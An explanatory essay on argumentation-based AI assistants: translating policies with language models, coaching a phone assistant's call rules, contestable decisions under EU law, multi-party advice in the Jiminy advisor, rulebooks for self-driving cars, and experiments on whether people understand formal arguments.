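In *LLM-COGNICA* (Koumi and Kakas, 2026), a language model translates a written policy into a controlled language, and a conventional program turns the translation into arguments and computes the decision. The model then rewrites the program's explanation in more natural English. A person can read and edit the translated policy before the program uses it.

The controlled language has seven sentence patterns, and their wording determines the priorities. A rule with ALWAYS is stronger than a plain IF rule, which is stronger than one with MAYBE. A necessary condition, which begins with ONLY IF, also takes priority over a plain IF rule.

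The main example is a company's policy on requests. All requests should go through the helpdesk, managers' requests should generally always be accepted, only collaborators' requests will be accepted, and requests without the necessary approvals must go back. There is also a rule about informal requests. Slightly shortened, the other four translated rules are:

```
IF request is via helpdesk THEN accept
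IF request is from manager THEN ALWAYS accept
ONLY IF agent is collaborator THEN accept
IF NOT necessary approvals THEN ALWAYS return
```

Suppose a non-collaborator sends a request through the helpdesk. The first rule supports accepting it, but the third rule is stronger and supports rejecting it, so the program rejects the request and gives both reasons. If a manager sends a request without approvals, two ALWAYS rules conflict and the program reports a dilemma. The policy's author can then exempt managers from needing approvals, or make approvals a condition of the manager rule.

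The original policy specifies only where requests should go, but the first translated rule adds that the company will accept them. Koumi and Kakas don't comment on this discrepancy, but a reader can find it by comparing two English sentences, which is much easier than it would be if the rule were written in symbols.

Koumi and Kakas tested the translation on 550 policies, most of them two or three sentences long. They used OpenAI's o3-mini as the translator and reviewed every result by hand. Of the 550 translations, 203 (37%) needed correction, and those of longer policies needed it more often. The model did well on many policies with explicit exceptions, but 91% of the policies that combined ordinary conditions with strong rules needed correction. It often missed cases where one rule should be stronger because of several sentences together, rather than because of a word such as "always".

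An automatic check of how similar each translation was in meaning to the original did little to identify which translations needed changes. About 35% to 40% needed them whether the similarity was high or low. This makes sense, because changing a single word, such as "always" to "maybe", can reverse a decision.

Language models also wrote the policies in this test, and people's spoken advice may be less tidy. But a user who corrects a phone usually gives one sentence at a time, so the error rate for whole policies may be higher than the rate for coaching.

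### From "my spouse" to r7

For the sentence about the spouse, a translator has to make four choices.

*Who is the spouse?* The user and the assistant are discussing a particular call, so the assistant can infer that "my spouse" is the caller, number S. It can also look for a spouse in the contacts, and it should ask if the contacts contradict this inference or list two numbers. Rule r7 will stop working if the spouse changes number. Developers could avoid this by writing r7 in terms of "the spouse is calling" and adding a separate rule that number S belongs to the spouse.

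The translator should reuse the conclusion "may interrupt", which r3, r4 and r6 already contain. LLM-COGNICA helps with this by giving the model a fixed list of possible conclusions. Its instructions include a similar case, in which "allow call from manager" becomes the conclusion "allow call" with the condition that the call is from a manager.

The translator should leave the condition "in a meeting" out of the rule. The complaint was about a meeting, but the user mentioned only the spouse's call, and adding the condition would narrow the advice without the user's consent. The user can narrow the rule if necessary.

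The sentence doesn't specify which rules r7 should override, and the translator in LLM-COGNICA had the most trouble with the strength of rules. Machine coaching avoids the problem by ranking each new rule above the older ones it contradicts. A translator that reads a whole policy document has no such order of events to rely on.

Taking priorities from the wording can let the assistant ask about a conflict. In LLM-COGNICA, the spouse's rule and "never interrupt me when I am with the director" could both be ALWAYS rules, which would produce a dilemma for the assistant to ask about. Under machine coaching, the director rule overrides r7 without warning. But three strengths are not enough for a long series of exceptions to exceptions.

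### Reading the rule back

Before adding r7, the assistant can state the rule in English and ask the user to confirm it. It should translate the formal rule back into English for this. If it repeated the user's own words, the user would agree even if the formal rule was wrong.

The word "may" could easily cause a mistake. In the user's sentence it gives permission, but a model might take it to express uncertainty and choose the MAYBE pattern:

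```
Intended:       IF number S calls THEN ALWAYS interrupt
Mistranslated:  IF number S calls THEN MAYBE interrupt
```

The second rule is weaker than the plain rule against interrupting meetings, so the phone would stay silent. Many users would accept the second rule if it were read back as "If your spouse calls, maybe I can interrupt you", because that sounds so close to the original.

The assistant could also test the new rule on the call that prompted the complaint. Similarly, when a user switches an existing rule on or off, Bowers and colleagues' tool shows which conclusions would change before the user commits. If the assistant reported, "With this rule, I would still have silenced your spouse's call on Tuesday," the user would know at once that something was wrong.

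The two checks catch different mistakes:

| Mistake | Rule read back to the user | Would the user notice? | Would replaying Tuesday's call reveal it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "when" becomes "only when" | "If anyone but your spouse calls, I may not interrupt you." | probably | yes, the phone stays silent |
| permission becomes uncertainty | "If your spouse calls, maybe I can interrupt you." | perhaps not | yes, the phone stays silent |
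| the rule contains the spouse's old number | "If your spouse calls, I may interrupt you." | no | yes, the phone stays silent |
| the rule has a new literal, "may disturb" | "If your spouse calls, I may disturb you." | probably not | yes, the phone stays silent |
| the rule has an extra condition | "If your spouse calls during a meeting, I may interrupt you." | perhaps | no, the phone rings |

The first check misses the old number because the sentence describes the literal without showing what it refers to. In Bowers and colleagues' tool, the language model writes the description of each new literal, so a wrong literal can have a reassuring description. The phone should also show the contact's name and number.

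The assistant should also read back the priorities: "This will override your rules against interruptions at night and in meetings at work." The user would then learn about the night calls before receiving one. But users will probably stop reading if every correction brings a long confirmation, so the assistant might mention only the overridden rules unrelated to the complaint.

### Why not leave the advice in prose?

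If a language model can interpret the user well enough to write r7, writing the rule may seem unnecessary. The user could keep a list of instructions in plain English, with a note that later ones take priority, and the model could read the list whenever a call came in. This would remove the translation step and its errors. It would also let the model use knowledge that nobody has put into rules. If the spouse texts "my phone died, I'll ring from Anna's", a model could work out that the next call from Anna's number is from the spouse, whereas r7 would not apply to that call.

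Koumi and Kakas gave o3-mini 80 ambiguous situations, together with the relevant policies in the controlled language. In about a third, two equally strong rules led to different decisions. In the others, it was unknown whether a necessary condition or an exception held. Their argumentation program answered "maybe" every time. o3-mini did so in only 40% of cases, and in 41% when it was set to reason for longer.

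The model was not necessarily wrong in the other 60%. Koumi and Kakas treated "maybe" as the right answer when an exception is unknown, but Michael's method would often give a definite answer. For example, if the phone cannot identify a caller during a meeting at work, r7 does not apply and r4 silences the call. The ties are clearer evidence against the model. Its "maybe" answers were spread evenly over the three kinds of situation, so it apparently picked a side in more than half of the ties, although nothing in the policy favoured either side. An early version of ChatGPT had almost never answered "maybe", so models were already improving, and o3-mini is now an old model.

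Nananukul and colleagues tested language models with a prompt alone and with a logic program added. The questions covered contracts, tax law, clinical trials and the rules of a fantasy game. Compared with the strongest alternative, the logic program improved results by up to 13.2% on questions about implications, but by at most 5.5% on questions about rules with exceptions. Newer models had already scored 90% to 95% on existing tests with simple prompts, so the researchers had to write harder questions. These results suggest that prose works fairly well in many cases. However, the language model gave the final answer even when it had the logic program, so the comparison doesn't show how well the logic program would have done alone.

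Neither experiment measured how often a model obeys an explicit ranking of instructions, which is what the phone's owner would need to know.

A formal rule base has a clearer advantage in consistency. Horner and colleagues found that language models gave varying output for the same input even with settings meant to prevent this. If a model decides every call from prose, it could interpret the same instructions differently from one day to the next. If it only translates the advice into rules, the variation matters only during translation, and the user can inspect the result before accepting it. The rule base will then treat the same facts in the same way until somebody changes a rule. Software can also search the rules for conflicts before they occur, and the user can replay an old call to test a correction.

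The same consistency makes translation errors persist. If r7 contains the wrong number, the phone will silence the spouse in every meeting until somebody notices, whereas a model reading the original sentence might have identified the caller correctly. A rule base is also limited to the literals its developers and users have given it. No rule can carry out even a sensible instruction like "Let urgent calls through" until the phone has a way to identify urgent calls.

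A phone assistant could therefore use a language model to draft rules and to supply facts that are hard to define, such as whether a call from Anna's phone is from the user's spouse. The rules would still determine whether the phone rings. If the model was wrong about Anna's phone, the user could see the error in the assistant's reasons and correct it.

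## Contesting advice and settling disagreements

An assistant can translate advice correctly and still have reason to object to it. The advice may conflict with a rule that developers made unconditional, or change decisions the user was happy with. People also have reasons to contest the assistant's decisions, and when several people advise the same machine, they may contest each other's advice.

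Most research concerns people contesting machines. In *Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation*, Leofante, Ayoobi and colleagues (2024) searched for peer-reviewed work on contestable AI since 2014 and noted that this work does not usually consider a machine contesting a person, for example because the person's assumptions are wrong. A phone assistant could contest its user's advice with two fairly simple checks, though nobody seems to have tested them together on real users.

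### Checking advice against strict rules

Suppose the phone's rule language allows strict rules, and the manufacturer has used one to require that official emergency alerts always sound. When the user gives a new rule, the program looks for strict rules that lead to the opposite conclusion. It then tests whether the new rule's conditions and theirs can be true at the same time.

If the user says "no sounds after midnight", this advice can conflict with the strict rule that emergency alerts must sound, because an alert may arrive at 2am. The assistant can accept the advice as a defeasible rule, since the strict rule overrides it whenever both apply, but it should warn the user that emergency alerts will still sound.

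If the user says "never sound emergency alerts", the strict rule applies in every situation where the new one does, so the new rule could never have any effect. The assistant should refuse to store it and explain why, because otherwise the user would see it in the list of rules and reasonably assume that it worked.

The check also has to follow chains of rules. "Switch yourself off at midnight" does not mention alerts, but a phone that is off makes no sound. The program can find this clash only if somebody has given it a rule that connects being off with being silent.

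### Replaying stored calls

The assistant can also test advice on its own records. For each stored call, it computes the conclusions from the facts at that moment, with and without the new rule. It then lists the calls whose outcome changes. The search for counterexamples that Guid and colleagues use with students works similarly.

Consider an invented log of 40 calls, which serves only as an illustration. The user has just said, "You may interrupt me when my spouse calls", and the assistant has drafted r7 with priority over r3 and r4. Other people made 31 of the calls, and r7 does not affect those. The spouse made the other nine. Six of these rang anyway, because they came outside meetings at work and outside the hours from midnight to 6am. Only three outcomes change:

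| Call from the spouse (illustrative) | What happened | With r7 |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday, 11:30am, in a meeting at work | the phone stayed silent and the user missed the call | rings quietly |
| Thursday, 2:30pm, in a meeting at work | the phone stayed silent, but the user saw the screen and answered | rings quietly |
| Sunday, 3am, at home | the phone stayed silent, and the user saw the screen and declined | rings at normal volume |

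The six calls that rang anyway still ring with r7, but the assistant now concludes that it may interrupt, whereas before it abstained on the question. The user doesn't need to hear about the change yet, but it will matter if they later add a rule that depends on "may interrupt".

The two calls during meetings support the new rule, while the Sunday call counts against it. The assistant could therefore say, "This rule would also have let through the call from your spouse that you declined at 3am on Sunday. Should your spouse be able to wake you at night?"

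If the user says no, the assistant can keep r7 above r4 but place r3 above r7. Leaving r3 and r7 unranked would not be enough, because the phone still rings when the assistant abstains from deciding whether it may interrupt.

A declined call is weak evidence of what the user wants. The spouse may have dialled by accident from the next room on Sunday, but when travelling might call at 3am only in an emergency. The log is reason enough for the assistant to ask about night calls, but not to exclude them without asking.

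A short log also misses rare situations. If a certain kind of call makes up 2% of all calls, a log of 40 calls has about a 45% chance of containing none. Even at 5%, the chance is about 13%. Finding that no past calls would have changed is therefore much less reassuring with a month of logs than with a year.

### Whether to comply, ask or refuse

The assistant's response to a problem should depend on who bears the consequences and how easily the user can undo them. Suppose the user says "silence all calls on Fridays", and the replay finds four Friday calls that the user answered. The assistant should list those calls and, if the user confirms the rule, add it without bringing them up again. The user may have changed their mind about Fridays, and they can delete the rule if it turns out badly.

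With r7, it makes more sense to ask about a narrower rule, because two of the changes fit the complaint and one goes against what the user did. The assistant could present both versions, "at any time" and "except at night", with the evidence for each. Both meeting calls fit either version, and the Sunday call favours the exception. *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI* (Yin, Miller and colleagues, 2026) recommends argumentation as a basis for this style of support, in which a system presents competing hypotheses with evidence for and against each, instead of a single recommendation.

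The assistant should refuse advice only when a strict rule forbids it. Developers then decide what it refuses by writing the strict rules, though the law may dictate some of them. Users should decide everything else, including how often the assistant may object. For the low-risk tasks that suit coaching, it would be hard to justify an assistant that put its own guess, based on 40 calls, above its owner's plain statement.

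Advice that mainly affects other people is harder to handle. A landlord who tells the assistant to decline all calls from tenants may miss a report of a gas leak. Replaying past calls can show how many the rule would block, but not whether the landlord is entitled to block them. If developers or lawmakers want the assistant to refuse such advice, they have to write a strict rule against it in advance.

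### What a contestable system needs

When a person contests a decision, the machine has to do more than explain itself. Leofante and colleagues list four requirements:

- *Explanations.* The system can explain its decisions or its general workings.
- *Grounds.* The person or machine that contests a decision can give reasons against it.
- *Redress.* The system can correct whatever a successful objection has exposed.
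- *Interaction.* Both sides can exchange explanations and objections, in ordinary or formal language.

They illustrate these with a bank that uses three rules:

```
employed, no career breaks   → continuous employment
continuous employment        → loan
no continuous employment     → no loan
```

In one example, an applicant who has a job but has taken career breaks is refused a loan. They can object to the refusal without knowing why it was made. If they learn that the breaks were the reason, they can add evidence, for example that their employer encouraged them to take the breaks for training.

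If the bank shows applicants the rules it applied, they can also contest its reasoning. An applicant who took parental leave could object that the first rule is biased against parents. Leofante and colleagues consider this a stronger objection than one the applicant could make if told only that career breaks were an important factor. A regulator could contest the same definition of continuous employment without referring to any particular applicant.

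Explanations of what would have changed a decision are less useful for contesting it. "You would have received the loan if you had taken no career breaks" suggests what the applicant should have done differently, but assumes the bank decided correctly.

To remedy the refusal, the bank could add a rule that employment also counts as continuous if all the breaks were for training or parental leave. Whether this is enough depends on the meaning of "no" in the third rule. If it means that nothing has established continuous employment, the new rule reverses the refusal. With Michael's explicit negation, the system would have abstained under the original rules instead of refusing this applicant, because none of those rules concludes that employment was *not* continuous.

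Leofante and colleagues argue that argumentation can meet all four requirements within one framework. Arguments and their defences provide explanations. Existing methods for revising a set of arguments or repairing a knowledge base could provide redress. Formal dialogues let participants persuade each other or share information. In some of these dialogues, both sides hold their views as sets of arguments, so an objection has the same form as the reasoning it attacks.

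This is a good argument for using argumentation, but a weaker one for their claim that it is "uniquely suited" to the purpose. Most of the methods they cite solve one part of the problem. They acknowledge that combining these methods into complete systems will take considerable engineering, that large applications will need faster solvers, and that evidence for their claim is still to come.

### A correction that reaches later cases

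*Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* (Dejl, Williams and Toni, 2026) applies a system called ArgEval to glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour. A language model reads clinical guidelines and lists the possible treatments. For each treatment, it drafts arguments for and against, scores each argument between 0 and 1, and states when the argument applies. For example, one argument against a treatment applies only if the tumour involves a part of the brain that controls an important function, or if the patient scores below 50 on a scale of general functioning.

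For a particular patient, the program removes the arguments whose conditions do not hold and computes a strength for each treatment from the rest. It first combines all the supporting arguments into one value s, and all the attacking arguments into another value a:

```
combined value = 1 − (1 − v₁)(1 − v₂) … (1 − vₙ)

strength = b + (1 − b)(s − a)    if s is at least a
strength = b − b(a − s)          if a is greater than s
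```

Here v₁ to vₙ are the strengths of the individual arguments and b is the treatment's starting score. In an invented case, b is 0.5, one argument of strength 0.8 supports the treatment, and one of strength 0.6 opposes it. The result is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6. If a doctor objects that the opposing argument should have a strength of only 0.2, the result rises to 0.8.

The doctor's change also affects every later patient to whom that argument applies. Dejl and colleagues call this global contestability and contrast it with earlier systems that combine language models with argumentation, in which a correction affects only the case at hand. They report that a correction to one case substantially improved the system's performance. ArgEval also performed competitively with a reasoning language model while using a fraction of the computing power.

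Machine coaching has the same property, since r7 applies to all later calls from the spouse. A general correction can also do harm across many cases, as the rule about the director did when it overrode r7. So doctors would benefit from replaying earlier patients' cases before changing a shared argument.

Unlike priorities, ArgEval's scores let weak reasons add up to outweigh a strong one. Ten supporting arguments of 0.3 each have a combined value of about 0.97, which is more than a single opposing argument of 0.9. This may suit a doctor who weighs evidence from many sources, but it would not suit a user who wants a prohibition to hold no matter how many reasons oppose it.

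*Argumentative Human-AI Decision-Making* (2026) recommends the same division of labour more generally, with a language model proposing arguments and a formal solver determining which are acceptable. Both this paper and ArgEval extend the proposal by Leofante and colleagues, but neither tests whether people contest decisions more successfully with arguments than with another method.

### What European law requires

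Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, covers decisions that involve no human and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. If an organisation makes such decisions because a contract requires them or the person has consented, Article 22(3) obliges it to at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

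Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation bases a decision about them on the output of certain high-risk systems, such as those that assess creditworthiness. The right applies if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then demand a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision. Article 86 does not itself give them a right to have the decision changed.

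The Digital Omnibus, a law amending the AI Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026, shortly before the Act's general application date of 2 August. The National Law Review reported that month that it postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, including credit assessment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties, so the postponement does not clearly cover it. But the right it grants depends on whether a system counts as high-risk, and people may find it hard to enforce before the classification rules apply.

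A bank's loan decision could fall under both laws. If an employee makes the decision after genuinely considering the system's output, Article 22 no longer applies, but Article 86 still can. A decision to silence a phone call would probably fall under neither law.

A rule trace, meaning the list of facts and rules behind a decision, covers only part of what these laws require:

| Requirement | What the rule trace provides | What is still missing |
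|---|---|---|
| Human intervention (GDPR) | a starting point for the reviewer | a person with the authority to change the decision |
| A chance to express a view (GDPR) | a particular rule or fact to respond to | somebody who receives and considers the response |
| A chance to contest the decision (GDPR) | possible grounds for an objection | a procedure that can reverse the decision |
| The system's role in the procedure (AI Act) | the system's own conclusion | how much the staff relied on it |
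| The main elements of the decision (AI Act) | the facts and rules the system used | plain wording and any reasons the staff added |

A trace also does not justify the rules. In the loan case, it would correctly show that the bank requires employment without career breaks and that the applicant had taken some. But the applicant would probably want to know why the bank has this requirement, and the rule base contains the reason only if somebody recorded it there.

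### When advisers disagree: the Jiminy advisor

Many machines have to take instructions from several parties, not just one person. In the method that Liao, Pardo and colleagues (2023) describe in *The Jiminy Advisor*, each party supplies its own rules, and the program looks for an agreement among them in three steps. They reject both majority voting and a fixed ranking that would, for example, always place the law above the manufacturer.

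Their example is a smart speaker that records people at home and comes across information about a serious danger to society. The parties are the law, the user and the manufacturer:

| Party | If | Then |
|---|---|---|
| Law | the manufacturer made the speaker | comply with the law |
| Law | the manufacturer does business in Norway | comply with the GDPR |
| User | the speaker collects data | protect privacy |
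| User | the speaker finds a threat | report it |
| Manufacturer | the speaker finds a threat | collect data without permission |
| Manufacturer | the manufacturer is registered in Norway | it does business in Norway |

All the conditions about the speaker are true, and the manufacturer is registered in Norway. Considered separately, the parties give different instructions: the law requires compliance, the user wants privacy and the manufacturer wants more data. The user's own rules also conflict, because protecting privacy rules out reporting the threat. In the example, the argument for privacy attacks the argument for reporting but not the reverse, so privacy wins.

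The program first combines all the parties' arguments and works out which attack which. Liao and colleagues use preferred sets, the largest sets of arguments that can defend themselves, because the grounded method often produces no recommendation. In this case there are two preferred sets. In one, the speaker collects data without permission and reports the threat, and in the other it protects privacy. The argument for complying with the law is in neither set because opposing arguments defeat it in both.

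The program next lets an argument combine rules from different parties, which allows arguments that neither party could construct alone. For example, the manufacturer's rule establishes that the manufacturer does business in Norway, and one of the law's rules adds that it must therefore comply with the GDPR.

In this example, the new argument makes agreement harder, because there are now three preferred sets:

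- comply with the law and the GDPR, and report the threat
- collect data without permission, and report the threat
- comply with the GDPR, and protect privacy

Combining rules can also settle a dispute. In another version of the example, the law permits companies that do business in Norway *not* to protect privacy, instead of requiring them to follow the GDPR. This system treats permissions as exceptions to obligations, so the legal permission defeats the argument for privacy. It also defeats the argument for collecting data without permission, because the example treats the two as conflicting. Only one set remains, in which the speaker complies with the law and reports the threat.

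*Ranking the parties.* If the conflict persists, the program applies rules about who takes precedence in the current situation:

```
the speaker collects data   ⇒  law above manufacturer
there is a threat           ⇒  law above user
there is no threat          ⇒  user above law
```

Because there is a threat, the law outranks the other two parties. The argument for complying with the law now defeats the argument for privacy, which was the only obstacle to reporting the threat. The speaker complies with the law and the GDPR, reports the threat, and does not collect data without permission. The obligation to report came from the user, but it takes effect only because the law defeats the user's privacy rule.

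The Jiminy method also ranks arguments that several parties helped construct. One argument outranks another if every party that contributed only to the first outranks every party that contributed only to the second. The argument for following the GDPR uses rules from the law and the manufacturer, so it beats the manufacturer's own argument for collecting data.

Liao and colleagues also prevent a party from using a disputed claim to raise its own rank. Suppose the employer outranks everyone else in an emergency, and the employer declares that a late report is an emergency. If another party's argument defeats that declaration, the employer cannot use it to gain precedence and then use that precedence to defend it.

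### What Jiminy leaves to its designers

The speaker's decision depends heavily on which conclusions the designers declare to be in conflict. The example treats "comply with the law" and "protect privacy" as incompatible, although the GDPR is a privacy law. If the designers had not declared this conflict, nothing would defeat the argument for privacy after the ranking. Even with the same precedence rules, the speaker would protect privacy and tell no one about the threat.

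Somebody also has to write the rules about precedence. Liao and colleagues assume these rules are given and suggest that their source will differ between applications. People must still decide whose advice counts most, but the rules make their decision public and specific. The parties can argue about whether a threat should place the law above the user, which is easier to discuss than a general ranking of laws, companies and customers.

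The ranking rules may still leave several possible answers, or none. In that case, Liao and colleagues suggest letting the machine choose freely among its available actions, or recommending the obligations from a group of sets that do not conflict. They do not recommend one solution for all cases.

The paper also suggests different stopping points for different uses. A self-driving car could begin with the simplest comparison and continue for as long as its deadline allows. For sensitive decisions, the parties might prefer to stop at the first step that produces an agreement, so that the system ranks the parties only when it has to. The paper illustrates the method with worked examples and proofs, but does not report a trial in which real companies, users and regulators supplied rules.

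### A spouse and an employer

The phone's user could easily face a smaller version of this problem. Suppose that on Monday the spouse tells the assistant, "You may interrupt when I call" and "Calls from the office may not interrupt after 7pm." On Wednesday the employer adds, "Nobody may interrupt a client meeting" and "Calls from the office may always interrupt." The assistant could resolve these conflicts in several ways:

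| Method | The spouse calls during a client meeting at 2pm | The office calls at 9pm |
|---|---|---|
| The latest advice wins | silent | rings |
| The employer has more authority | silent | rings |
| The spouse has more authority | rings | silent |
| Neither has priority, so the assistant abstains | rings | rings |
| The employer has priority in working hours and the spouse at other times | silent | silent |

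Giving priority to the newest rule works well when one person changes their mind, but when two people disagree, whoever speaks last wins. The spouse could repeat the first rule on Thursday and the employer could repeat theirs on Friday, without either giving a better reason. The assistant should therefore store who gave each rule and use recency only to settle conflicts between rules from the same person.

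A fixed order of authority stops this contest, but it gives a person priority even in matters that have little to do with their role. For example, an employer has a good claim to decide what happens in a client meeting, but a much weaker claim to decide whether the phone rings during dinner.

If the assistant abstains, the developers' default decides between the two advisers, so abstention isn't neutral. Here the default is to ring, so the phone rings in both cases. Abstention is still useful if the assistant tells the user about the conflict and asks which advice should take priority, preferably before the next client meeting.

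The last row uses a context-dependent rule like those Jiminy applies in its third step. It seems the best starting point, because each adviser has priority where their claim is strongest. The spouse's urgent calls would still need an exception, such as one for a second call within five minutes. The user should approve both the ranking and the exception, since they own the phone and have to deal with both advisers. If the employer owns the phone, the user might have to negotiate.

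### Rulebooks for vehicles

The advisers need not agree on everything. With a rulebook, a method used by developers of self-driving cars, public authorities could set some priorities and leave the rest to the manufacturer. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) describe its use at the company nuTonomy in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*.

A rule in a rulebook is a function rather than an if-then statement. It measures how badly a possible outcome violates some aim, with zero meaning no violation. A speed rule might measure the time the car spends above 45 km/h, and a safety rule might measure the kinetic energy that a crash transfers to human bodies. The measures matter because a car sometimes cannot obey every rule but must still act.

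A rulebook also records whether one rule ranks above another, the two rank equally, or their order is unspecified. Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if, for every rule that x violates more than y does, there is a higher-ranking rule that x violates less than y does.

Suppose an obstacle blocks part of the lane and the car can choose between four paths:

| Path | Obstacle blocks the path | Crosses the lane boundary | Passes too close to the obstacle | Length |
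|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | yes | no | yes | shortest |
| b | no | no | yes | longer than a |
| c | no | yes | no | longer than b |
| d | no | yes | no | longest |

The rulebook ranks avoiding blockage highest and a short path lowest. Staying in the lane and keeping a distance from the obstacle come in between, with neither ranked above the other. These priorities are enough to determine that a is the worst path and that c is better than d, but not whether b or c is best. The car chooses b if a developer ranks staying in the lane higher, and c if the developer ranks keeping a distance higher.

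With either choice, path a remains the worst and c remains better than d. The developer can therefore complete the rulebook without reversing the rankings that follow from the agreed priorities. Censi and colleagues say that national regulations based on public debate should ideally set the priorities between conflicting rules. Developers then settle any priorities that remain unclear until all the rules are in a single order.

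Three of the people behind this work, Tichakorn Wongpiromsarn, Konstantin Slutsky and Emilio Frazzoli, published a fuller version in *IEEE Transactions on Robotics* in February 2026. Iowa State University's *For autonomous robots, not all rules are equal* summarises it. In Slutsky's example, the law could make avoiding harm to people or property the highest priority. Below that, manufacturers could decide whether staying in the lane matters more than keeping away from the kerb.

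Wongpiromsarn contrasts this with the common practice of weighting every goal and choosing the action with the best total score. If speed has too much weight, the car may drive aggressively, and the reason is hard to see from a single number. Dividing goals into hard limits and softer preferences does not solve the problem either, because a car that cannot avoid every collision still has to choose what to do.

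After an accident, a rulebook can also help investigators judge whether the car chose one of the best available actions under the agreed priorities. The university reports that the new algorithms outperformed standard planning methods in situations where those methods fail, but its summary gives no figures.

Strict ranking works badly when the highest rule measures harm on a fine scale, because even a tiny reduction in harm then outweighs any delay, and the lower rules matter only when two paths tie exactly. Designers can reduce this problem by ignoring small differences, as the distance rule does by counting only paths that come closer than a chosen limit. They can also give rules equal rank. *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (2026) points out that a rulebook with all its rules at equal rank corresponds to the usual method of weights.

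A single order of priority may also not suit every journey. *ScenicRules* (2026), a set of driving tests based on rulebooks, notes that for an ambulance on duty, making progress may outrank keeping to the correct side of the road. For this reason, it describes its own orders only as baselines. Another approach, which *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025) attributes to Xiao and colleagues, makes every rule comparable with every other. This gives clearer instructions, but the authorities and developers would have to settle every priority in advance.

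The spouse and the employer could use a partial agreement in the same way. They might agree only that emergencies come first and that client meetings take priority over ordinary personal calls. The user could then decide about lunch breaks, evenings and holidays, and the assistant would reject any new priority that contradicted the two they had agreed on.

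## Testing whether people understand the system

Users have to understand what the assistant's rules do before they can correct it or agree on priorities with a spouse and an employer. That they can understand the rules was the claim with the least support when Michael proposed machine coaching in 2019. Several experiments with human participants are relevant, but most tested how people judge arguments in plain English or learn a strategy from rules, which is less than a phone's owner has to do.

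### Four things a test can measure

"Understanding" can mean several things, and a test of the phone assistant could measure any of these:

- *Predicting the next decision.* The user says what the phone will do when a colleague calls during an office meeting at 7pm on a Tuesday. (It rings at normal volume, because r2 stops applying at 5pm and the assistant can no longer conclude that the user is at work.)
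- *Finding the faulty rule.* The phone keeps its volume low on a public holiday, and the user traces this to r1.
- *Writing a correction that works.* The user gives advice that repairs the mistake without spoiling decisions that were right.
- *Feeling informed.* The user reports that the explanation was clear or satisfying.

Somebody can do well on one of these tasks and badly on another. Most people would expect a phone to stay silent in a meeting, so they could predict many decisions correctly without reading any rules. A user might see that r1 causes the errors on public holidays and still give the advice "my sister may interrupt me", which doesn't change r1. An explanation such as "I silenced this call so that you could concentrate" may satisfy users, but it doesn't help them with any of the other tasks.

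For a machine that takes advice, users' ability to write a working correction matters most. Their ability to predict what the phone will do matters too, since users who can't may not notice that it needs correcting. Satisfaction is the easiest to measure because it takes only a questionnaire, but it is weak evidence of either ability.

### Whether people agree with the logic

Explanations are easier to follow if people already reason roughly as the system does. Cerutti, Tintarev and Oren (2014), in *Formal Arguments, Preferences, and Natural Language Interfaces to Humans*, tested whether people who read arguments in plain English reach the conclusions that a formal system derives from them. The system, which Prakken and Sartor developed for legal reasoning, gives rules priorities, as Michael's language does. But a rule's conclusion can also be that one rule has priority over another, so the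 parties can argue about which rule should win.

Each participant read one short text. In the basic version, two speakers disagree and the text gives some reason to prefer the second. In the text about politics, for example, a politician claims that a region's citizens would be poorer after independence, and a financial expert presents a document showing that they would not. The extended version adds an argument that weakens the second speaker's position. In the politics text, the moderator mentions newer research that casts doubt on the expert's document. The formal system accepts the second speaker's position in the basic version and draws no conclusion in the extended one.

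The experiment ran on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Of the 366 people who started, 199 failed a short English test and 6 dropped out. The other 161 answered as follows (the group sizes follow from the published percentages):

| Text | People | First speaker is right | Second speaker is right | Cannot tell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather, basic | 20 | 5% | 50% | 45% |
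| Politics, basic | 19 | 5% | 63% | 32% |
| Used car, basic | 22 | 0% | 68% | 32% |
| Romance, basic | 16 | 13% | 69% | 19% |
| Weather, extended | 19 | 16% | 21% | 63% |
| Politics, extended | 19 | 21% | 11% | 68% |
| Used car, extended | 21 | 24% | 24% | 52% |
| Romance, extended | 25 | 48% | 36% | 16% |

Across the basic texts, 48 of 77 people (62%) gave the same answer as the formal system. Cerutti and colleagues also report a majority for the extended texts, but their percentages correspond to 40 of 84 people (48%), which is the largest group but not a majority.

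The text about a romantic relationship accounts for most of the shortfall. Only 16% of its readers said they could not tell, and nearly half sided with the first speaker. Cerutti and colleagues suggest that people may be more willing to take sides on a personal subject. They also point out that this text had a different logical form, because its extra argument directly contradicted the reason for preferring the second speaker. No other text had this form, so the experiment cannot separate the two explanations.

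The subject also mattered when the logical form was the same, as in the basic texts about the weather and the used car. In the weather group, 45% refused to choose, compared with 32% in the car group. Most of the undecided weather readers gave reasons to do with forecasts, such as "All weather forecasts are notoriously inaccurate." The undecided car readers mostly said that they lacked information. With about 20 people per group, the difference in percentages could easily be chance, but the written reasons show that at least some participants used knowledge that was not in the text.

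Phone owners will also fill gaps in an explanation with what they know about meetings and spouses, whether or not the assistant has this knowledge. Their task is easier than the participants' in one respect, because the assistant can tell them that r7 takes priority over r4. The participants had to judge for themselves whether an expert deserves more trust than a politician. About a third of the participants declined to choose in the basic texts, and some of them might have accepted the formal answer if the text had stated the priority.

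### When one argument defends another

In Michael's method, the program fully accepts an argument once it has rejected everything that attacks that argument, as with the low volume in the r9 example.

Rahwan, Madakkatel and colleagues (2010), in *Behavioral Experiments for Assessing the Abstract Argumentation Semantics of Reinstatement*, ran two studies to see whether people do this too. One of their examples has three arguments:

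1. Mary does not limit her phone use, so she has a large phone bill.
2. Mary has a speech disorder, so she limits her phone use.
3. Mary is a singer, so she does not have a speech disorder.

The second argument attacks the first, and the third attacks the second, so all the standard methods accept the first argument again. Participants' confidence in arguments like the first recovered only partly when the third appeared.

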